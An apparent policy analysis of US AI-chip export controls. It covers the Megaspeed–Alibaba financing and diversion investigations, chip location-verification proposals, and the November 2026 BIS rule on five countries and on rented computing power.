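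The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) reports that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, ordered most of its servers from Aivres, a Californian company with ownership links to Inspur, a Chinese server maker that the United States blacklisted in 2023. The main customer was Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba. Some of the server purchases closely match rental contracts.

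| Speedmatrix's order from Aivres | Apex's contract with Megaspeed |
|---|---|
| 2,248 H200 servers for $547 million | 2,248 computing modules for $445 million |
| 249 GB300 modules for $804 million, plus $136 million of components | 44,820 petaflops of computing power for $1.1 billion |

The 249 GB300 modules cost about $3.2 million each, a plausible price for a full rack of 72 chips. Such a rack performs about 180 petaflops on 16-bit numbers (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second), so 249 racks would perform about 44,820 petaflops. The matches are probably not a coincidence, and they suggest Megaspeed bought particular hardware to fill Alibaba's orders.

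Apex also seems to have provided much of the money. A March 2025 entry records a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 systems, or about $3.4 million each, roughly the price of a rack. Cheong and Liang (2026), in *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*, found that Speedmatrix had pledged equipment to Apex as security in June 2024. Culper Research, an investment firm that stood to profit if Nvidia's shares fell, had alleged in May 2026 that Alibaba financed Megaspeed's purchases with billions of dollars sent through Apex.

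This financing doesn't prove that anyone broke the law. A customer can pay in advance, and take security over the equipment in case the supplier fails, without owning it. But a customer that chose the hardware, paid for it and held a claim on it would look like the real buyer, and investigators could argue that Megaspeed had acquired the chips on its behalf. C4ADS found that Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China. If its ultimate parent had its headquarters there, Megaspeed would have needed licenses for its restricted chips from late 2023.

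Alibaba says that Apex never diverted chips in violation of American restrictions, and Megaspeed says it complied with all applicable laws. The New York Times reported that Alibaba had co-founded a laboratory with ties to China's military, a claim Alibaba calls "groundless" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Alibaba, Megaspeed’s backer, co-founded a military-linked AI lab*). Proof that the military used the rented chips would be more serious than the financing, because some military uses were already forbidden.

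### Whether Megaspeed's chips reached China

The main reason to suspect physical diversion is that Nvidia counted equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's data centers, 50,000 fewer than Megaspeed had imported. The missing chips could have gone to China, but they could also have been in warehouses, in transit or at sites Nvidia had not visited. Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none were diverted.

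The records that Reuters reviewed describe a real data center business and do not show hardware reaching China. In May 2025, Megaspeed agreed to take 96 megawatts of capacity in Malaysia for seven years for $897 million, with a $300 million bank guarantee. A company that only wanted to forward chips to China would hardly need that capacity, though a company could run a real business and also smuggle chips.

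In November 2026, Bloomberg reported that a GB300 rack was at a Shanghai data center linked to Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive. Bloomberg traced the rack to the manufacturer Gigabyte, according to *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026). Shuoyao, which had pledged the rack as collateral for a loan, described its ties to Megaspeed as ordinary commercial cooperation. The rack shows that at least 72 of Nvidia's best chips reached China, but it does not explain what happened to Megaspeed's 50,000 chips.

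### The investigations

The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. It asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. That month American and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed and interviewed Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation, and Commerce paused its own inquiry at Justice's request, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026). Nobody had reported charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia by November 11, 2026.

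On November 23, BIS put Megaspeed, Apex and five related companies on the Entity List, with a presumption of denial. It cited a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion, but did not say that any diversion had occurred, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out.

Singapore investigated Huang and released her because there was "no basis for further prosecution," according to Prime Minister Lawrence Wong in AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026). Singapore is still investigating whether Megaspeed broke its laws. Malaysia is examining whether a Megaspeed subsidiary re-exported its servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according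 to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A credible count could settle much of the dispute over the 50,000 missing chips.

American officials took 17 months to go from the inspection to the blacklisting. Speedmatrix ordered the 249 GB300 racks in July 2025, a month after Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. Even if Aivres never delivered them, the order shows that Megaspeed could still look for chips through another supplier.

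### How much computing power Chinese companies rent

Nobody has published a reliable total for rented chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese companies had access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including chips they rented abroad. Epoch's figures imply that about 2 million were inside China at the end of 2025, including smuggled ones. The difference suggests that Chinese companies rented roughly 800,000, but ChinaTalk's estimate alone ranges from 1.8 million to 4.8 million, so the real number could be far from that.

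*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives an upper limit, not an estimate, for how much US computing power China rents. About 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 through 2025 were available for customers worldwide to rent.

The Megaspeed contracts are firmer evidence of how much computing power Chinese companies wanted. If each of Apex's 615 systems was a 72-chip Blackwell rack, they would contain about 44,000 chips. Each chip is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 in 8-bit arithmetic, the measure Epoch uses, so together they would equal roughly 111,000 H100s. That is about a sixth of Epoch's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025. AsiaOne also reports that Apex paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance for computing power in Southeast Asia.

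Rented chips were legal and came with a working data center, while a smuggled chip can cost 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price and the buyer has to avoid customs officers. In one respect, rented chips are also a smaller problem for the United States, because officials can order a data center to stop serving a customer but can do very little about a smuggled chip in Shanghai.

### Why diversion is hard to detect

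BIS has few officers stationed abroad, and each covers several countries and can visit only a small share of the buyers there. A visit also shows only that the chips were on site that day. The delivery checks of the 1990s had the same weakness, and a rack of AI chips is easy to move by truck. One broker on Epoch's list arranged a $120 million order for 2,400 chips, which was large enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia staff. Epoch still counts those chips among those allegedly diverted.

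Resales within a country make chips harder to track. Before November 2026, one Malaysian company could generally resell chips to another without a license, as long as neither was Chinese-owned and the chips were staying in Malaysia. After two or three such sales, the original supplier may not know who has the chips, and the last owner never signed the statement the supplier relied on.

When investigators catch a repeat offender, they can reconstruct earlier shipments from its records, so they may eventually learn about far more smuggling than they stop. This helps prosecutors but doesn't recover the chips. In the Supermicro case, BIS had put a hold on shipments to the suspected front company long before prosecutors made the allegations public.

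### Location checks and other remedies

The most discussed remedy is to make chips report their location. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would require location checks for exported AI chips, but it does not appear to have become law. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, argues that BIS lacks the resources to stop smuggling by other means.

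A trusted server can confirm that a chip is nearby by timing its reply. A round trip of 5 milliseconds means the chip is no more than about 500 kilometers away. This would work well in Singapore, because a reply from Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometers away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. It would work less well in Hanoi, because a chip in the Chinese city of Nanning, only about 300 kilometers away, could also reply within 5 milliseconds.

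Smugglers can't make a signal travel faster, but they might extract the secret key that identifies a chip and use it to answer a location check from a computer in Malaysia. They could also disconnect the chip. BIS could then use the unanswered check to decide where to send its few inspectors, which is probably the main benefit of the checks. The checks would do nothing about older chips already in China, or about rentals, because rented chips stay where they are permitted to be.

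Controlling rentals requires checks on customers instead. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that cloud companies' billing records are already good enough to show who is using how many chips. Identity checks would have been easy with Apex, whose registered address is in a building that Alibaba leases. A more careful customer could use a front company or split its orders among several data centers, so officials would have to compare records across companies and countries. The remote-access bill that the House passed in January 2026 would give BIS clearer authority to require such checks.

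Some researchers want chips that count their own calculations and stop at a licensed limit, wherever the customer is. Ansari found no working prototypes. Chipmakers would need an estimated 18 months to 4 years to develop such chips, which would then take another 4 years to become common enough to matter.

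## The five-country rule of November 2026

The United States has made chip sellers and data centers responsible for knowing who uses their computing power, because chips that count their own calculations are years away. A rule in force since November 19, 2026, requires a license to send AI chips to most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It also requires a license for chips in any data center, anywhere in the world, that rents out large amounts of computing power to companies from China and other restricted countries.

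The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes "Super Intelligence" in the rule where it used to write "artificial intelligence," because an executive order changed the term. The new term does not limit the rule to more advanced kinds of AI.

In its announcement, BIS (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The announcement did not explain the arrangement. One risk is that BIS officials will have to interpret and enforce wording they did not draft.

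The government published the rule days after the scandal over Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed. But the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) calls the rule "long-awaited," and the rule amends ten parts of the export regulations, so the scandal probably affected its timing more than its content.

### Licenses for the five countries

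The license requirement covers shipments into the five countries and transfers within them. A Malaysian company now generally needs a license to sell its H100s to another Malaysian company, even if neither has Chinese owners. Most such resales used to require no license. An unlicensed resale now breaks American rules in itself, so investigators no longer have to prove that the chips ended up in China.

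The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS also threatened import restrictions, new license requirements and a worse position in the American export control system for governments that tolerate evasion.

BIS said it chose the five countries because of their risk of diversion. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objects that the rule gives no country-by-country evidence and doesn't explain how officials will measure success.

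The public evidence is much stronger for some of the five countries than for others. Malaysia and Singapore are at the center of the Megaspeed investigations. Ang (2026) reports in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* that Indonesian officials who inspected a Megaspeed subsidiary found server racks without processors. This suggests that nobody had installed the chips there. Thailand has a large electronics and logistics industry, but so do many countries with honest exporters. The best-known smuggling cases don't involve Brazil, though BIS may have secret evidence about it or expect smugglers to move there next. C4ADS traced restricted chips through India, which is not on the list, so BIS may have considered more than the risk of smuggling.

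### The exemption for American companies

In the five countries, a seller doesn't need a license if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. The seller must instead report these sales every month, and the first reports were due on December 1, according to Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*.

Suppose Microsoft and a Malaysian cloud company each order 5,000 GB300s for data centers in the Malaysian state of Johor. Microsoft's supplier can ship at once and report the sale. The Malaysian company's supplier has to apply for a license and wait, so customers who need computing power that month will probably rent it from Microsoft. Gayed, who writes for investors and recommends Nvidia's shares in the same article, welcomes this advantage for American companies. A Malaysian government that wants its own cloud industry has good reason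 to resent that advantage.

There is a security case for the exemption, because American prosecutors can reach a company in Seattle far more easily than one in Kuala Lumpur, and a large cloud company would risk its whole business by smuggling. But an American headquarters doesn't guarantee honesty. Employees of the American server maker Supermicro are among the defendants in the largest smuggling case, and a smuggler could register a company in the United States and open a branch in Malaysia. If BIS has enough staff to read the monthly reports, it might spot an unknown company buying thousands of chips.

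The AI Diffusion Framework also favored American cloud companies, but it held them to security standards and limited how much of their computing power they could put abroad. The exemption in the 2026 rule requires only reports.

### How the limit on rented computing power works

Since 2009, BIS has held that providing computing power over a network is not an export. Wiley concludes that the new rule narrows this position without abandoning it. BIS still doesn't control the rental itself, but it requires a license to export or transfer chips if the seller knows that they will serve customers from restricted countries above a set limit. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that they will, so a seller can't escape the requirement by avoiding obvious questions.

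The requirement also applies if a data center changes its business later. The EAR can treat a change in an item's use as a transfer, even if the item never moves. If a data center bought H100s for German customers and now wants to rent 1,000 of them to Alibaba, its owner or operator therefore has to get a license.

Morrison Foerster points out that BIS also closed a common way around export rules. Foreign-made products are often exempt from American controls if American parts make up only a small share of their value. That exemption doesn't apply here, so an American chip is still subject to the rule after a manufacturer builds it into a foreign server.

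The limit is 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s, for customers headquartered in Macau or a country in D:5, the arms embargo group. BIS also applies it to customers whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places, so Alibaba can't avoid the limit by renting through a Singaporean subsidiary. Data centers count together if their operators network them to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole.

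For example, a German company might rent H100s to a Chinese customer from data centers in Frankfurt and Warsaw.

1. The customer rents 500 H100s in Frankfurt. They come to 7.9 million TPP (500 × 15,800), which is below the limit.
2. It rents another 400 in Warsaw. They come to 6.32 million, also below the limit.
3. If the German company runs the two sites as one system, BIS adds them together. The total is 14.22 million TPP, so the rental needs a license.
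4. If the company runs the sites separately, neither exceeds the limit. It could also keep them linked and cut the Warsaw rental to 250 chips, for a total of 11.85 million.

The limit is about 200 of the newer GB300 chips (12,000,000 ÷ 60,000), so only two full racks of 72 fit under it. Alibaba's contracts with Megaspeed appear to have covered about 615 racks, so the rule would clearly have applied to them.

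A few hundred chips are still useful. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours for the training run of V3, on chips with the same TPP as the H100. A developer with 760 H100s could repeat that run in about five months (2,800,000 ÷ 760 ≈ 3,700 hours). But a developer at the frontier needs far more chips, and can't easily train one model across many unconnected sites.

The limit is easier to get around when running models than when training them. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of 50 unrelated data centers and send different users' requests to different sites. It would have 35,000 chips in total, and each data center would stay below the limit unless BIS treated the company's routing of requests as a link between them.

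Operators also need to know whether BIS adds together the computing power used by different customers. Ten Chinese start-ups that each rent 100 H100s from the same data center would use 15.8 million TPP between them. BIS's explanation refers in one place to "an entity" and in another to "companies," so a cautious operator would count all ten together. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up computing power to be key issues in the public comments.

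### Recommender systems and the review policy

BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems," which choose the products or videos a user sees, because it did not think they posed the same security threat. A Chinese retailer can therefore rent more than 760 H100s to recommend products to its customers.

The exemption spares a large and mostly harmless business, but it is hard to police. ByteDance uses recommender systems and also develops advanced AI models, and similar chips can be used for both. BIS would have to rely on the operator's records and its willingness to question one of its largest customers.

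BIS will review applications for other large rentals case by case, which is more lenient than the presumption of denial it applies to sales to Chinese companies' foreign operations. A Chinese company that wants to buy 1,000 B300s for its own data center in Malaysia should expect a refusal, but BIS might let a Malaysian company rent the same number to it. The difference makes some sense because officials can order the Malaysian company to end the rental. But if BIS approves many of these applications, Chinese developers will keep getting the computing power that the rule is supposed to deny them.

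### The 90-day deadline

Data centers that were already renting out more than the limit before the rule appeared have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. This period applies only to those existing services, but Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reported that companies with pending or ongoing chip sales had 90 days to get licenses. The only grace period for shipments was 30 days, for certain goods already on their way, so a seller who relied on Johnson's account and shipped chips to a new Thai customer in December could have broken the law.

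Operators must have the license by the deadline, and applying by then is not enough. The operator of a data center in Johor that has rented 5,000 H100s to Tencent since 2025 could apply promptly and still miss the deadline because BIS was slow.

BIS warned that operators without a license would "face future export restrictions," which probably means they would find it harder to get more chips. This threat is oddly indirect, because the usual penalty for ignoring a license requirement is a fine or prosecution. BIS may have chosen it because many of these operators bought their chips legally and started renting them out when BIS's opinions allowed it. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about the legal status of such earlier services "contestable."

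The threat should still work on a company that plans to grow, but an operator with no plans to buy more American chips has less to lose, particularly if most of its income comes from Chinese customers.

### Tighter checks at chip factories

Many chip design companies don't own factories and instead send their designs to a manufacturer such as TSMC. A restricted company could try to get AI chips made by using a design company in another country as a front.

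BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (January 2025) already requires factories and packaging companies to presume that certain advanced chips are controlled AI chips unless they can show otherwise, for example because BIS has approved the designer. The November 2026 rule gives them fewer ways to overcome that presumption if the designer comes from a country to which AI chip exports require a license.

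A Singaporean company that designs an advanced chip for cars could therefore have more trouble getting it made, even if the chip has nothing to do with AI. Its simplest solution may be to seek BIS's approval as a designer. The change has received less attention than the rules on data centers, but it may matter more to countries that want their own chip industry.

### The end of the framework and the groups that remain

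The rule formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Framework, 18 months after BIS announced it would not enforce the framework. BIS removed the worldwide license requirement, the country allocations, and the exceptions for partner countries and small orders. It also removed the control on model weights, so a developer no longer needs a license under that control to send a closed model abroad. BIS kept the exception for chip and server manufacturing and its broad claim of authority over foreign-made AI chips.

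The rescission ended the legal uncertainty over ordinary sales. A company that sells 5,000 H100s to a Polish data center today doesn't need a license, and no longer has to rely on BIS's promise not to enforce the license requirement.

BIS also restored the older license requirements for groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. With the five named countries and the special terms for the Emirates, this means that countries are in practice treated in one of five ways.

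| Position | Examples | Terms for AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Germany, Japan, Poland | No license for most buyers |
| Named for diversion risk | Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | License, except for buyers with US headquarters |
| Older middle group, in D:1 or D:4 but not D:5 | Saudi Arabia, Vietnam | License |
| Special terms | United Arab Emirates | License, except for government agencies and approved companies |
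| Restricted, in D:5, and Macau | China, Russia | Presumption of denial, with case-by-case review for the H200 and weaker chips going to China or Macau |

The headquarters rule and the limit on rentals apply everywhere, including in the open group.

This arrangement has some odd results. The exemption for American buyers covers only the five named countries, so Microsoft apparently needs a license to send chips to its own data center in Vietnam but not to one in Malaysia, even though BIS considers Malaysia a high diversion risk. The license requirement for Vietnam comes from older concerns that BIS applied to AI chips in 2023.

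### How governments and companies reacted

Singapore objected to the implication that it was a smuggling center. Its government called the country "a trusted international business hub" and said it did not condone companies using their links with Singapore to break other countries' laws. Digital minister Josephine Teo sought "trusted access" for legitimate businesses (Ng, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*, 2026). By November 18, the two governments had agreed to follow up on arrangements for such access (CNA, *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements*, 2026). Singapore may therefore negotiate better terms before the comment period ends.

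Thailand was the most accommodating. Its vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, promised closer scrutiny of data centers and said, "We don't want to be a hub for transshipment." Indonesia said it was studying the rule and asking companies how it might affect investment. Three days before the rule, Malaysia had announced that it was checking with customs officials whether imported chips had since left the country. Early press coverage focused on Southeast Asia, and Ang listed the four countries there but not Brazil.

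China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying that America's most advanced AI chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy." Nvidia's newest chips are not for sale to China, but US officials had approved sales there of 879,000 chips of the H200's class or below.

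Data center companies were cautious. "It's still an interim rule," said Serene Nah, who runs Digital Realty's Asia-Pacific business. BIS put the rule into force without asking for comments first, but it will accept them until January 19, 2027, and could then change the text. Because Digital Realty has its headquarters in the United States, chips that it bought for itself in the five countries would be exempt. But if a Malaysian customer installed its own chips in a Digital Realty building, the customer's supplier would probably still need a license.

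### Bills on remote access

The rule works only by controlling exports and transfers of chips, so it doesn't reach chips that an American cloud company buys and installs in Virginia. A Chinese company could apparently still rent thousands of those chips, although it would need a licensed supplier to rent as many in Malaysia.

Congress has considered closing this gap with the Remote Access Security Act. The bill, which the House passed on January 12, 2026, would let BIS control foreigners' use of American technology through the internet or cloud services, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The Senate version has two Republican and two Democratic sponsors, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. The bill still needs the Senate's approval and the president's signature. If the Senate doesn't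 pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access "a path of least resistance" for restricted buyers and predicts that the bill will require more checks on customers. Clear authority from Congress would also make BIS's position easier to defend in court, because BIS would no longer have to treat a new customer as a transfer of chips that never moved. But the bill could cover much more than the rule does. The June order on Anthropic's models showed how disruptive controls on remote use can be, so Congress would have good reason to limit the new authority to large amounts of computing power.

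### How the design serves the four aims

The rule helps most with aim 1, keeping chips and computing power from restricted states. Rough estimates suggest Chinese companies rent over a quarter of the computing power available to them, and the largest of those rentals outside the United States now need permission. The controls on resale in the five countries should also make smuggling harder. But shell companies that lie to suppliers can also lie to BIS, and smugglers can move to a country that isn't on the list.

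It is too early to measure the rule's effect. BIS has not had time to decide many applications, and existing rentals can continue until February. Black-market prices in China may offer an early sign. Smuggled chips were selling there for up to twice the manufacturer's price, and that markup should rise if the rule works, unless Beijing lets in more of the licensed H200s.

The rule does little to keep the largest clusters under trusted jurisdiction (aim 2). The exemption encourages American ownership of data centers in the five countries, but the host governments could still seize the buildings. BIS also removed the framework's limits on cluster size in most of the world, so an Indian company, for example, can now build a cluster as large as it can afford.

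To get buyers to accept security standards (aim 3), BIS relies more on threats than on rewards. The first responses were much milder than South Korea's when Japan downgraded it in 2019, probably because the five countries have no quick substitute for American chips. Thailand's promise to watch data centers more closely is encouraging, but it has yet to act on it. Because BIS did not publish its evidence, a government that wants to get off the list has to guess what to fix or ask in private talks, as Singapore is doing.

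For aim 4, keeping foreign buyers on American technology, the rule is much better than the framework in countries like Poland and India, which no longer face a limit. In the five countries, its effect on this aim depends heavily on how quickly BIS issues licenses. If local companies wait for months, American cloud companies will gain customers at first, and governments will have more reason to pay for alternatives. Data centers that lose Chinese tenants could try to win them back by installing Huawei's chips, but Huawei can't yet make enough to meet demand in China.
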